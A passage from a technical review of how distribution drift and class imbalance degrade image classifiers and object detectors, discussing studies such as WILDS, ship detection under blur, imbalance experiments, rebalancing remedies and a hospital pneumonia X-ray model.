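Some of the loss might have occurred without any drift, if the later images are harder to classify. To check this, Koh and colleagues trained another model on the same number of images, half of them from the later years. It reached 57.4% on the later test images overall and 48.6% in its worst region. The original model scored 4.4 points lower overall and 16.3 points lower in the worst region. Its own scores had fallen by 6.7 and 26.0 points between the earlier and later images. About a third of the apparent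 loss disappears with the fairer baseline, although this baseline may be slightly too low because the new model had to learn both periods.

The same issue affects object detectors. In the WILDS task of finding heads of wheat in overhead photographs, some regions grow wheat more densely, and densely packed heads are harder to tell apart in any region. A detector that had also trained on images from the test countries scored 63.3%, against 49.6% for one that had not. In a task of estimating household wealth from satellite images, the correlation between estimates and survey results was 0.60 with images from the test countries in the training set and 0.45 without them. These figures are the lower of the correlations for urban and rural areas. The difficulty of the test images was roughly constant within each comparison, so drift probably explains most of these losses.

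WILDS includes only datasets on which performance fell substantially, so it does not show how large losses usually are. One rejected dataset consists of photographs taken from cars. The task was to identify which of nine types of object, such as trucks and pedestrians, appeared in each picture. A model trained on New York photographs had an accuracy of 87.9% there and 86.9% in California. Another, trained on day and night pictures in roughly equal numbers, had an accuracy of 89.7% on non-daytime pictures alone and 87.1% on the mixture. This second test was mild because the training data already included night pictures. Koh and colleagues point out that recognising tail lights is easier than drawing an accurate box around a car at night, and that earlier studies had found losses at night for tasks that require locating objects. A developer therefore cannot assume that a detector will handle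 a change well because a classifier did.

### Changes in the imagery

ObjectNet, a test set that Barbu and colleagues published in 2019, contains photographs with deliberately varied backgrounds, object rotations and viewpoints. Ordinary photographs rarely vary this much, since people tend to photograph a chair upright, from the front and in a room. Koh and colleagues cite ObjectNet as evidence that changes in rotation and viewpoint degrade performance.

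Aerial images have similar regularities. If all the training images are taken from directly overhead, a truck always appears as a long rectangle. An image taken at an angle also shows the truck's side, and a building may hide part of the truck. The label is the same, but the features that identified trucks in training may be missing. ObjectNet's design also weakens the association between an object and its usual surroundings. The overall drop in performance on ObjectNet therefore has several causes, and measuring how much each contributes requires comparing images that differ in only one respect.

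Blur is easier to isolate because researchers can add it to existing images. In *Effects of Model Drift on Ship Detection Models* (2024), Agarwal, Vo and colleagues trained YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, on clear satellite images from a collection of 3,896. They tested it on images with increasing amounts of Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. A larger averaging window gives a stronger blur. Average precision is the single-class version of the measure used for the animal detectors, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

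| Averaging window | Average precision | Number of detections | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | 0.777 | 603 | 0.606 |
| 5 × 5 pixels | 0.561 | 485 | 0.606 |
| 7 × 7 pixels | 0.417 | 388 | 0.579 |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 0.304 | 311 | 0.535 |
| 11 × 11 pixels | 0.197 | 222 | 0.480 |

At the strongest blur, average precision was about 75% lower and the detector made 63% fewer detections. The ships in these images are very small, and blurring averages their pixels with the surrounding water, which weakens their outlines and their contrast with the sea.

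Agarwal and colleagues suggest that falling confidence could serve as a warning where no labels are available. In their own results, however, the mildest blur cut average precision by 28% while mean confidence stayed at 0.606. One likely reason is that the mean includes only detections with a confidence of at least 0.25, so ships that fall below that threshold drop out of the mean instead of lowering it. The number of detections did fall by a fifth, but it would also fall when fewer ships were present. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) evaluates dedicated drift detectors instead.

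The experiment also doesn't show how much of the loss was avoidable. Blur destroys information, so even a detector trained on blurred images would miss some ships, and the study included no such detector for comparison. It tested only one detector design and one kind of degradation. A loss measured on a single network can also be partly due to chance. For another WILDS task, Koh and colleagues trained ten networks to recognise tumours in tissue images, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. The networks' accuracy at a new hospital averaged 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points.

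### Unfamiliar varieties and new classes

Operational data can contain objects that look unlike any training example even when the camera and surroundings are the same. If a detector learned the class "truck" from box trucks and tankers, a logging truck is an unfamiliar variety of a known class. The detector can still label it correctly, but it has no correct label for an object from a new class, such as an excavator.

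*BREEDS* (Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) tests whether models can recognise unfamiliar varieties of a known class. It groups the fine-grained classes of ImageNet into broader ones and places different subclasses in the training and test sets, so a model might learn "dog" from some breeds and have to recognise others. This changes P(X|Y), the appearance of the class, without editing the photographs. The change of subclasses did not significantly affect people who took the same tests, which suggests that the new varieties were still recognisable members of their classes. The models fell well short of solving the tasks, even with training methods designed to make them more robust.

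The misnaming of a new class follows from how most classifiers compute their output. The network produces a score z for each class on its list, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

The sum runs over the classes on the list, so their probabilities always add up to one. Suppose an excavator receives scores of 1 for car, 4 for truck and 1.5 for bus. The formula gives "truck" a probability of 88%, which means only that the excavator resembles a truck more than it resembles a car or a bus. Tamang and colleagues describe the same situation with a classifier for dogs and cats that is given an image of a fox. Many detectors instead score each class separately, so all the scores for an excavator can be low, in which case the detector does not report it.

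New classes reduce accuracy by a predictable amount if the model must assign every object to a known class. If a share q of the objects belongs to new classes and the model is right on a share a of the rest, its accuracy is a(1 − q). With 90% accuracy on known classes and 10% new objects, this is 81%. New classes also lower the precision of known ones. Suppose a model labels 200 vehicles "truck" and 180 of them are trucks, a precision of 90%. If 40 excavators now receive the same label, precision falls to 75%. Recall for trucks does not change, and a test that contains only known classes would not reveal the drop in precision.

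Wildlife cameras in a new region often record both unfamiliar backgrounds and new species. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that these two changes sometimes make accuracy collapse. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) was designed to test this combination. It attributes the difficulty to an "innate inability" of the methods of the time, which blames the methods too much, since no classifier can correctly name a species that is missing from its list. The earlier camera-trap experiment avoided new species by staying within one region, and Koh and colleagues removed test images of species absent from the training set. The losses in both studies therefore exclude the effect of new species, which would probably make them larger.

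### Whether a measured loss predicts real losses

A fall in test scores can come from the way researchers built the new test set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Image classifiers scored lower on the new photographs although the classes were the same, which seemed to show that even slight drift was harmful.

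Engstrom and colleagues replied in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that part of the loss came from how the new images were selected. The builders of the new test set asked annotators whether each candidate image showed its supposed class, and used the share who agreed to match the new images to the old ones. That share is a noisy measure of how clearly an image shows its class, because only a few people judge each image.

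Suppose half of the candidate pictures for a new test set are clear ones that 90% of all people would accept, and the other half are ambiguous ones that 60% would accept. Ten annotators judge each picture, and the builders keep those with at least eight votes. About 93% of the clear pictures pass, and so do about 17% of the ambiguous ones, because they happened to get favourable annotators. The pictures that pass have an average vote share of 90%, but it would be 85% if everyone voted. So the new test set is less clear than its builders believe. If they match it to an older set whose true average is 90%, models will score lower on it for a reason unrelated to their ability to handle drift. The satellite images had a similar problem, since part of the difference was that the later pictures were harder.

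Artificial corruption avoids this difficulty because researchers can compare scores on the same pictures before and after adding noise or blur. But the results may not apply to natural drift. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic corruption transfers poorly to natural changes between datasets. This is plausible because added noise leaves the place, the objects and the class frequencies unchanged. A model can learn to ignore the noise and still depend on snow-free roads to find cars. Koh and colleagues cite a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

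Koh and colleagues also cite an exception, a study in which training with artificial blur improved performance on photographs with real blur. Synthetic tests seem informative when they reproduce the change that will occur in use. The ship experiment is therefore more relevant to an operator who expects blurred images than to one who plans to use the detector over an unfamiliar harbour.

Designers of benchmarks for satellite images have to choose between control and realism. *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests models on six tasks with twelve types of artificial corruption. *RSPDBench* (2026) argues that the severity of these corruptions is not tied to the specifications of real sensors, and that benchmarks with natural drift usually change several factors at once, which makes it impossible to trace a failure to a particular defect in the images. Both criticisms are sound. Operators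 can use a benchmark with natural drift to estimate how much performance they may lose by moving to a new region, and a controlled one to test whether a sharper camera would help.

### Large pretrained models

Most of the experiments above used networks that are small by the standards of 2026. Many developers now start with a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, and adapt it to their task with a smaller set of labels. Such a model might handle drift better because its training images cover more places, seasons and sensors.

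*EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) tested eight foundation models for satellite and other geospatial data on 11 tasks and five types of drift, including changes of region, period, scale and sensor. Each task paired a dataset that matched the training conditions with one that did not. The models performed around 20% worse on the data that did not match, whatever their size, design, pretraining or method of adaptation. They were about as robust as general-purpose image models, and even as models trained only on labelled examples. No model was best throughout. With all their parameters adapted to the task, the top three models each ranked first on one or two types of drift.

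This is the strongest evidence here against relying on pretraining to prevent losses, because it covers many models and several kinds of natural drift. The 20% figure is less certain as a measure of drift's own effect, because the paired datasets come from different conditions and one may be harder than the other for any model. The objection in *RSPDBench* also applies, since a dataset from another region may also come from another season and contain different objects.

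Pretraining can still be useful when pretrained and smaller models lose a similar proportion of their performance on new data. If a pretrained model scores 90 on familiar data and a smaller model scores 70, and each loses a fifth, they score 72 and 56 on the new data. The pretrained model loses more points but still scores much higher. Gordon, Belongie and colleagues (2026) found in *MMEarth-Bench* that pretraining tends to improve robustness when labelled data are limited, but this does not imply that pretraining removes the loss in an unfamiliar region.

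How developers adapt a pretrained model also affects its performance under drift. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) adapted several CLIP models, which are widely used general-purpose image models trained to match images with captions, to the wildlife-camera and satellite tasks from WILDS. It reports better performance under drift with a penalty that keeps the adapted model's outputs close to the original's. This suggests that ordinary adaptation can remove some of the robustness a model gained in pretraining.

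A model may also score well under drift because its pretraining data overlaps with the test data. If a foundation model has already learned from images of the supposedly new region, the test measures recall of familiar conditions as well as the ability to handle unfamiliar ones. The satellite collection used in WILDS has been public since 2018, so later models may have learned from its images. Overlap is hard to rule out when developers do not publish their training data. Koh and colleagues excluded MegaDetector, a publicly available animal detector, from their wildlife-camera experiments partly because its training set was not public, which made controlled experiments difficult.

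On satellite images, the pretrained models in EarthShift were no more robust than the others, so there is little extra robustness so far that overlap between pretraining and test data could explain. If some of these models had seen the test regions during pretraining, their loss in an unfamiliar region could be even larger than 20%. For general-purpose models such as CLIP, a convincing test would be to remove from the pretraining data all images that resemble the test set, retrain the model, and measure how much of its robustness remains.

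There is less evidence on object detectors than on classifiers. *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery* notes that the field lacked a standard dataset for testing detectors in unfamiliar regions. Classifier results are a poor substitute because, in the camera-trap experiments, the same move to new sites doubled the classifier's error but lowered the detector's score by only seven points.

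## Experiments on class imbalance, alone and combined with drift

The experiments on new places and degraded images did not control the number of training examples per class. In some of them, performance seemed to fall most on rare classes. At new wildlife cameras, for example, macro F1, which counts all species equally, fell much more than accuracy. Class imbalance may therefore make rare classes more vulnerable to drift, in addition to lowering performance on them when there is no drift. To test this, researchers have to control how many training images each class has.

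### Imbalance without drift

Buda, Maki and Mazurowski (2017), in *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks*, created imbalance by deleting images from balanced training sets. They started with 5,000 images of each handwritten digit (MNIST), 5,000 small colour photographs in each of ten classes (CIFAR-10), and 1,000 photographs in each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In most of the resulting datasets, all common classes had the same number of images, and all rare classes had the same smaller number. Two quantities describe this "step imbalance":

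- μ is the share of classes that are rare.
- ρ is the number of images in a common class divided by the number in a rare class.

With μ = 0.5 and ρ = 10, for example, five classes of CIFAR-10 have 5,000 images each and the other five have 500.

The test images came from the same collections, so each class looked the same as in training, but the test sets contained equal numbers of every class. This is a label shift when the training set is unequal. Accuracy would mix the effect of this shift with any loss in the ability to tell classes apart, so Buda and colleagues relied mainly on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), averaged over all classes. For a single class, AUC is the probability that the model scores a random member of the class higher than a random non-member. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect ranking, and it does not depend on the model's decision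 threshold.

AUC fell substantially as ρ or the number of rare classes grew. CIFAR-10, the harder task, was far more sensitive than MNIST, where ρ had to be about 100 times as large to cause a similar drop. On ImageNet, AUC was 99.5% with the full training set and about 90% when 900 of the 1,000 classes had only ten images each. The reduced set had 109,000 images instead of a million, so some of the drop may come from having less data overall.

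To test whether the distribution of images among classes matters as well as the total, Buda and colleagues compared step imbalance with "linear imbalance", in which class sizes decline in equal steps from the largest to the smallest. With μ = 0.5 and the same ρ, both types have the same total number of images, but step imbalance lowered AUC much more, so they concluded that the distribution also matters. That conclusion is correct, but in a ten-class dataset step imbalance leaves five classes at the minimum size, while linear imbalance leaves only one. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of unequal class sizes from the effect of having few images in a class.

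Their results with oversampling are more informative. Oversampling repeats randomly chosen images of the rare classes until all classes are the same size. It adds no information about the rare classes, yet it raised AUC in most of the tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Part of the drop in AUC must therefore come from the imbalance itself, because the common classes contribute most of the terms in the training loss. Oversampling did not restore AUC to the level of the complete dataset, which suggests that the rest of the drop comes from the missing images.

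Oversampling was one of seven remedies in the comparison. Undersampling instead discards images of the common classes. Two-phase training starts with an oversampled or undersampled dataset, then retrains the last layer on the original one. Thresholding leaves training alone and divides the model's output for each class by the frequency of that class in the training data. The remaining two remedies combined thresholding with oversampling or undersampling. On the two smaller datasets, oversampling gave the best AUC in almost every case, and two-phase training usually fell between oversampling or undersampling and no remedy at all. ImageNet gave a different result, as these AUC figures show (the last row averages three runs):

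| Rare classes | Images per rare class | No remedy | Oversampling | Undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 100 | 99.41% | 99.35% | 96.85% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 20 | 96.31% | 95.06% | 94.98% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 10 | 90.42% | 88.31% | 85.39% |

Undersampling did worst throughout. In the first case it discarded 810,000 of 910,000 images to match the 100 rare classes, so being near-optimal in the worst case of Chatterji and colleagues did not help it here. Oversampling also did slightly worse than no remedy. Buda and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may be due to chance, and that they had not tuned the training settings to these much smaller datasets. In the most extreme case, however, all three runs without a remedy scored higher than all three with oversampling. Ten images repeated a hundred times are probably a poor substitute for a thousand different images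 when the network must distinguish 1,000 classes.

### Sensitivity to lighting and background in rare classes

A useful classifier gives the same answer when only the lighting or background changes, a property called invariance. In principle, a network could learn from thousands of truck images that shadows don't matter and apply this to a vehicle class with only a few examples, since shadows affect all vehicles in much the same way. *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) tested how far networks transfer invariances from large classes to small ones.

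They used Kuzushiji-49, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes, and made three versions of it. In one they rotated every character by a random angle, in another they gave it a random background brightness, and in the third they thickened or thinned its strokes. They then deleted training images until 7,864 remained, with 4,828 in the largest class and five in the smallest. To avoid confusing rare classes with difficult ones, they repeated this with 30 random orders of the classes, so that a character common in one dataset could be rare in another.

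To measure invariance, they compared the network's class probabilities for a test image x with those for a randomly transformed copy x′:

eKLD = average of Σ P(k|x) · ln[P(k|x) / P(k|x′)]

The sum runs over all classes k, and the average covers many images and transformations. eKLD stands for expected Kullback–Leibler divergence. A lower value means more invariance, and the value is zero if the probabilities never change. Suppose a network gives an image a 90% probability of being a truck and 10% of being a car. If a darker background changes this to 60% and 40%, the image contributes 0.23 to the average. If it changes the probabilities to 30% and 70%, which reverses the decision, the image contributes 0.79.

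For all three transformations, eKLD was higher in smaller classes. For instance, the networks had learned to ignore rotation when classifying common characters, but much less so for rare ones. The pattern also appeared with a second network design.

Resampling helped only in part. Zhou and colleagues trained some networks in the ordinary way at first, then showed them all classes equally often in the last part of training. At a given class size, these networks were generally more invariant, but their invariance still depended heavily on class size. A further experiment suggests that this is because resampling repeats a rare class's existing images and adds no new angles or backgrounds. Every class in that experiment started with five original characters, and the larger classes contained only more transformed copies of those five. The networks were again less invariant on rare classes, so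 the number of variations a network sees in a class matters even when the number of original characters is the same.

These experiments don't measure drift directly, because the test used the same kinds of transformations as training. Their relevance to drift is an inference, though a strong one. If a network's output for launchers changes with brightness even within the range that the training images covered, then a move to a darker region should harm recognition of launchers more than of trucks. How much more is uncertain, because eKLD measures changes in probability, not errors. For example, it rises when confidence falls from 99% to 70%, even if the predicted class stays the same.

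Zhou and colleagues also tested whether greater invariance improves performance. They trained a generative model to learn the typical variations in the dataset without information about classes, then used it to create varied versions of the training images. Adding this step to resampling made invariance more even across classes. Balanced accuracy, the average recall over all classes, rose from 42.2% to 50.0% on the dataset with varied backgrounds and from 39.5% to 49.2% on the one with varied strokes.

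Some of this gain must come from something other than invariance to the transformation under study. On the dataset with varied backgrounds, generated variations worked better than unlimited use of the true background change, which gave 44.2%. The generative model had probably also learned natural variations in handwriting. It raised balanced accuracy on a long-tailed set of German traffic signs from 64.5% to 75.2%, but did not improve it on iNaturalist, which has 8,142 classes of plants and animals. In the largest classes it could reduce invariance, because its images were worse than the real ones.

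### How the two losses combine

If drift harms a rare class more than a common one, the total loss depends on how often the rare class appears in operation. In an invented example, a detector looks for trucks and missile launchers, and launchers make up 5% of objects in both the training data and the original operational data. Recall is 0.95 for trucks and 0.70 for launchers. A new environment lowers recall to 0.90 for trucks and 0.35 for launchers. Separately, launchers may rise to 40% of objects.

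| Conditions | Recall for trucks | Recall for launchers | Share of launchers | Overall recall | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.70 | 5% | 0.9375 | – |
| New environment | 0.90 | 0.35 | 5% | 0.8725 | 6.5 |
| More launchers | 0.95 | 0.70 | 40% | 0.8500 | 8.75 |
| Both changes | 0.90 | 0.35 | 40% | 0.6800 | 25.75 |

The separate losses add up to 15.25 points, but both changes together cost 25.75. The remaining 10.5 points are an interaction. It equals the increase in the share of launchers multiplied by the extra recall that launchers lose compared with trucks:

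0.35 × (0.35 − 0.05) = 0.105

The interaction disappears if either factor is zero. If the new environment had lowered recall by five points for both classes, it would have caused an overall loss of five points, and the combined loss would have been exactly 5 + 8.75 = 13.75 points. The interaction can also make the overall loss smaller than the sum. This would happen if launchers became rarer in the new environment, even though the detector would be just as bad at finding them.

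The second row shows how a common class can hide a drop in recall for a rarer one. The detector finds only half as many launchers as before, but overall recall falls by just 6.5 points.

This arithmetic holds whatever the reason launchers lose more recall than trucks. Launchers might be harder to recognise because of camouflage, for example, rather than because they have fewer training images. The character experiments support scarcity of training images as one cause, because Zhou and colleagues assigned the class sizes at random.

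### Classes that are common in one place and rare in another

A dataset from several places or sources can contain many launchers overall but almost none in snow. Yang, Wang and Katabi (2022) studied this kind of imbalance in *On Multi-Domain Long-Tailed Recognition, Imbalanced Domain Generalization and Beyond* by counting training images for each combination of class and domain, where a domain is one place or source, such as a camera site.

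The first experiment combined two collections of digits, one of handwriting on patterned backgrounds and one of photographed house numbers. It varied the class frequencies in each collection and always tested the network on equal numbers of every digit from both. When each collection had balanced classes, accuracy was 90.5% despite the difference in appearance. When both were imbalanced in the same way, the network still learned that a digit in one collection resembled the same digit in the other. Accuracy was lowest when the common digits in one collection differed from those in the other.

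Yang and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut. Suppose a training set contains 950 trucks and 50 launchers photographed in summer, and 50 trucks and 950 launchers photographed in winter. There are 1,000 of each vehicle, so the classes are balanced overall. However, a network that labels every vehicle in snow a launcher and every other vehicle a truck is right for 95% of the training images, so training does little to teach it what a launcher looks like. In a winter when most of the vehicles were trucks, it would usually be wrong.

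They also found traces of this in the embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent images. A network handles several domains well if images of the same class lie close together, even when they come from different domains, and images of different classes lie far apart. Yang and colleagues combined these distances into a single quantity, which closely followed test accuracy. They computed it for 20 networks with different training settings, for every pattern of class frequencies. The outcome depended more on the training settings when classes were imbalanced. All 20 networks did well when both collections were balanced, but with imbalance, especially when different classes were common in the two collections, more of them had poorly arranged embeddings and much lower accuracy.

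Their second set of experiments used real differences between domains. One dataset contained ten classes from four of Beery and colleagues' wildlife-camera sites, with test images balanced across classes and sites. The table gives the accuracy of two methods on combinations of class and site, grouped by number of training images. Balanced retraining first trains the network on the data as they are, then retrains only the final layer on equal numbers of images from each class.

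| Training images of the class at that site | Ordinary training | Balanced retraining |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 85.6% | 89.7% |
| 20 to 100 | 69.6% | 90.4% |
| 1 to 19 | 66.1% | 83.9% |
| None | 14.4% | 12.9% |

In the last row, the network had seen both the site and the animal in training, but never together. Its accuracy was little better than the 10% expected from random guessing. It probably relied on the background, as Beery and colleagues described, and had learned to associate that background with other animals. In a separate test at new sites, a network with ordinary training reached 46.1% accuracy. That figure also covers common animals, so the comparison is rough, but a background the network associates with other animals may reduce accuracy more than an unfamiliar one.

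Balanced retraining raised accuracy by about 21 points for combinations with 20 to 100 images and by 18 points for those with fewer. It did not help combinations without any images. For the combinations that had images, much of the loss therefore came from a final layer that favoured common animals rather than from an inability to recognise rare ones.

Some of the differences between rows may have other causes, because the rows contain different animals and a rare animal may also be hard to see. The pattern also did not hold in every dataset. In a dataset of seven classes of objects in different artistic styles, accuracy was 98.0% for combinations with fewer than 20 images, slightly higher than for those with over 100. In another, with 65 classes of objects, accuracy was about 63% both for combinations with fewer than 20 images and for those with none. A model can evidently learn much of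 what it needs about a class from other domains if the class's members look similar there and the background is not misleading.

Yang and colleagues also tested their training method, BoDA, on domains absent from the training data. BoDA pulls together the embeddings of the same class from different domains and gives scarce combinations of class and domain as much influence as common ones. Average accuracy in unseen domains rose from 63.3% to 65.5% across five datasets. The largest gain, from 46.1% to 50.2%, was at new wildlife-camera sites, in the dataset with the most severe imbalance.

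Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that imbalance affects performance under drift. The result points that way, but their method combines balancing with domain alignment, and alignment could help by itself. In familiar domains, adding the balancing part raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points. The same comparison in unseen domains would be better evidence.

### A study that found little effect of imbalance

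By contrast, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the Loss Curve* that changed class frequencies barely lowered accuracy, whereas noise in the images lowered it by about 20 points. They trained generative models on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, then used the models to produce labelled images. For these images, they could calculate the exact probability of each class, and hence the best accuracy any classifier could achieve, which was 99.77%.

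The networks in the drift experiment were trained on 5,000 generated images with different class proportions and amounts of random noise. The noise level is the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. All networks were tested on the same 2,000 images, which had balanced classes and no added noise. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of three runs for the main combinations.

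| Class proportions in training | Noise in training | Test accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | None | 97.67 ± 0.10% | – |
| 70/20/10 | None | 97.38 ± 0.20% | −0.28 |
| Balanced | 0.10 | 95.70 ± 0.87% | −1.97 |
| Balanced | 0.15 | 76.92 ± 13.02% | −20.75 |
| 50/30/20 | 0.05 | 97.03 ± 0.38% | −0.63 |
| 70/20/10 | 0.10 | 95.65 ± 1.03% | −2.02 |

The last two rows combine imbalance with noise, which allows a small test for interaction. Proportions of 50/30/20 alone led to a loss of 0.22 points and noise of 0.05 alone to a loss of 0.08, which adds up to 0.30. The combined loss was 0.63. With proportions of 70/20/10 and noise of 0.10, the separate losses add up to 2.25 points, and the combined loss was 2.02. These differences go in opposite directions and are both smaller than the variation between runs, so the experiment shows no sign of an interaction.

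Its conditions were favourable, however. Even at 70/20/10, the rarest class made up about 500 of the 5,000 images, a hundred times as many as the smallest character class of Zhou and colleagues. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet and had to distinguish only three classes. If the rarest class accounted for the whole loss of 0.28 points, its recall would have fallen by less than one point. This is consistent with the results of Buda and colleagues, whose networks tolerated much more imbalance on an easy task than on a hard one. The result is weak evidence of how a detector would perform with a dozen launchers in its training data.

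Khorasani and colleagues added noise to the training images and tested on clean ones. Operators usually have the opposite problem, where a network trained on clean images is given noisy ones, and it may react to the noise differently. The loss of 20 points is also very uncertain, because its standard deviation over three runs was 13 points.

They also claim that the noise did more damage than imbalance at a comparable distance between the old and new distributions, but their appendix contradicts this. The distance they report compares only class frequencies, so it is almost zero by construction for noise with balanced classes. The experiment therefore cannot establish which type of drift is more harmful at equal size. It does show that moderate imbalance can be harmless when a task is easy and every class has hundreds of examples.

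### Reweighting and resampling

Developers often try to counteract imbalance by reweighting, which multiplies the loss on each image of a rare class by a large factor, or by resampling, which shows the model such images more often. Buda and colleagues left reweighting out of their comparison because they considered it equivalent to oversampling. Zhou and colleagues tested both reweighting and resampling on long-tailed versions of the traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives balanced accuracy, which ought to favour methods that help rare classes.

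| Method | Traffic signs, 43 classes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 68.9% | 70.7% | 38.7% |
| Reweighting throughout training | 41.3% | 71.9% | 30.1% |
| Resampling throughout training | 55.1% | 69.2% | 33.1% |
| Reweighting at the end of training | 69.6% | 75.2% | 41.1% |
| Resampling at the end of training | 64.5% | 74.3% | 41.0% |

Both methods lowered balanced accuracy on the two tasks with many classes when used throughout training. The most common traffic sign had 1,907 training images and the rarest had five. Under the weighting formula used, one image of the rarest sign counted about 350 times as much as one of the most common. A few images can then dominate whole training steps, which probably explains why the result for traffic signs also varied widely between runs.

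This seems to conflict with the recommendation of Buda and colleagues to oversample until all classes are equal. They also found no sign that oversampling makes networks memorise the repeated images. Part of the difference may come from the measure, since a badly placed threshold lowers balanced accuracy but doesn't affect AUC. Their CIFAR-10 tests were also milder, with at least 100 images in each rare class. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and as few as ten images in some, oversampling lowered their AUC too.

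Waiting until the end of training to correct for class imbalance worked better in every case. The network can first learn general features from all the images, then adjust how readily it predicts each class. Yang and colleagues found the same with balanced retraining of the final layer, which raised the average accuracy of ordinary networks over their five datasets from 77.6% to 79.2%.

There is also a mathematical reason why weights may have little lasting effect on a flexible network. Suppose the score for the correct class exceeds the score for the only other class by m. When m is large, the loss on the image is close to e^(−m). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

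w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 350 therefore has the same effect as reducing the lead m by ln 350, or about 5.9. If the network can classify every training image correctly, it can keep increasing all the leads, so a fixed difference of 5.9 matters less and less. Shimodaira's result implies the same limit for models that can reproduce the true relation between inputs and labels.

### What rebalancing does to probabilities

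A rebalanced model overstates the probability of rare classes unless someone corrects for the true class frequencies, and the right correction changes as those frequencies change in the operational data. Suppose launchers show a certain shape three times as often as trucks do. A model trained on equal numbers of each gives a 75% probability of a launcher when it detects that shape. The correct probability is 14% when launchers are 5% of objects and 67% when they are 40%.

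If launchers rise from 5% to 40%, the model trained on balanced data is only slightly too confident, whereas a model that learned the original frequencies still assigns the launcher a probability of 14% and misses it. Rebalancing amounts to assuming that rare classes will become common, so whether it helps or harms depends on whether they do.

It offers no such protection when drift changes how objects look. If fog makes the same shape equally likely to come from a truck or a launcher, the correct probability of a launcher is the share of launchers, 5% or 40%. Both models still output a higher probability because of the shape, and adjusting the class frequencies does not remove that error.

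Correcting a rebalanced model may also be harder than the formula suggests. Buda and colleagues divided the outputs of oversampled networks by the original class frequencies. In theory, this corrects twice for the same imbalance, because a network trained equally often on all classes should not be biased towards any of them. Yet the combination gave some of their best accuracies on a balanced test set. The networks apparently remained biased towards the common classes, perhaps because they had fitted the few repeated images too closely to assign high probabilities to new ones. Buda and colleagues advise against the second correction after undersampling, which repeats no images. Developers should therefore check a rebalanced model's probabilities on held-out data before applying any formula to them.

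### Adding variety instead of repetition

Repeating images doesn't teach a network to ignore new conditions, so developers can alter the images of rare classes instead. Zhou and colleagues use a generative model to learn these alterations, but simpler methods can work as well. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, resampling with RandAugment, a standard set of random image alterations, gave a balanced accuracy of 78.8%, compared with 77.3% for the generative model. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 45.5% and 42.7%. The generative model did better when both methods used a loss function designed for imbalanced data. Changes in rotation and brightness are easy to imitate, but a realistic change from bare ground to snow is much harder.

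Images from other places can also supply variety. In an experiment with digits, Yang and colleagues found that when a class was rare in one collection, the embeddings of its test images lay closer to those of training images of the same digit in the other collection than to those of the few in their own. For a detector with only five launchers from its own region, photographs of launchers from elsewhere may therefore be more useful than extra copies of those five. The developers would also need to add trucks from the same places, since otherwise the network could learn to recognise the place instead of the launcher.

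## Measurements on systems in use

Most measurements of machine-learning models on operational data come from hospitals, where researchers can run a model on patient records and compare its outputs with the recorded diagnosis or outcome. In most of the studies below, no doctor was using the model, and only the sepsis studies scored a model as it ran on live patient data. In every study, several things may have changed between training and use, so a lower score can have causes other than drift.

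### A pneumonia model that recognised hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays and tested them at other hospitals. Their 158,323 images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 1992 to 2015), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York (2009 to 2016) and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The table gives the AUC, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

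| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana | Tested at NIH and Mount Sinai together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

The network trained at NIH scored 0.055 lower at Mount Sinai than at NIH, and the one trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.085 lower at NIH than at Mount Sinai. It is fairer to compare both networks on the same test images, as Koh and colleagues did for satellite images. By that comparison, the NIH network had the larger loss. It scored 0.107 below the Mount Sinai network on Mount Sinai's images, while the Mount Sinai network scored only 0.033 below the NIH network on NIH's images. The Indiana results are too imprecise to show a loss for either network, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

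The network trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on their combined test images, but 0.805 and 0.733 at each hospital separately. AUC is the share of pairs, each with one pneumonia image and one image without pneumonia, in which the network scores the pneumonia image higher. At the frequencies above, about 73% of the pairs in the combined test set consist of a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia and an NIH image without it. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image orders all those pairs correctly without using any information about the lungs. With half credit for pairs from the same hospital, this ranking gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

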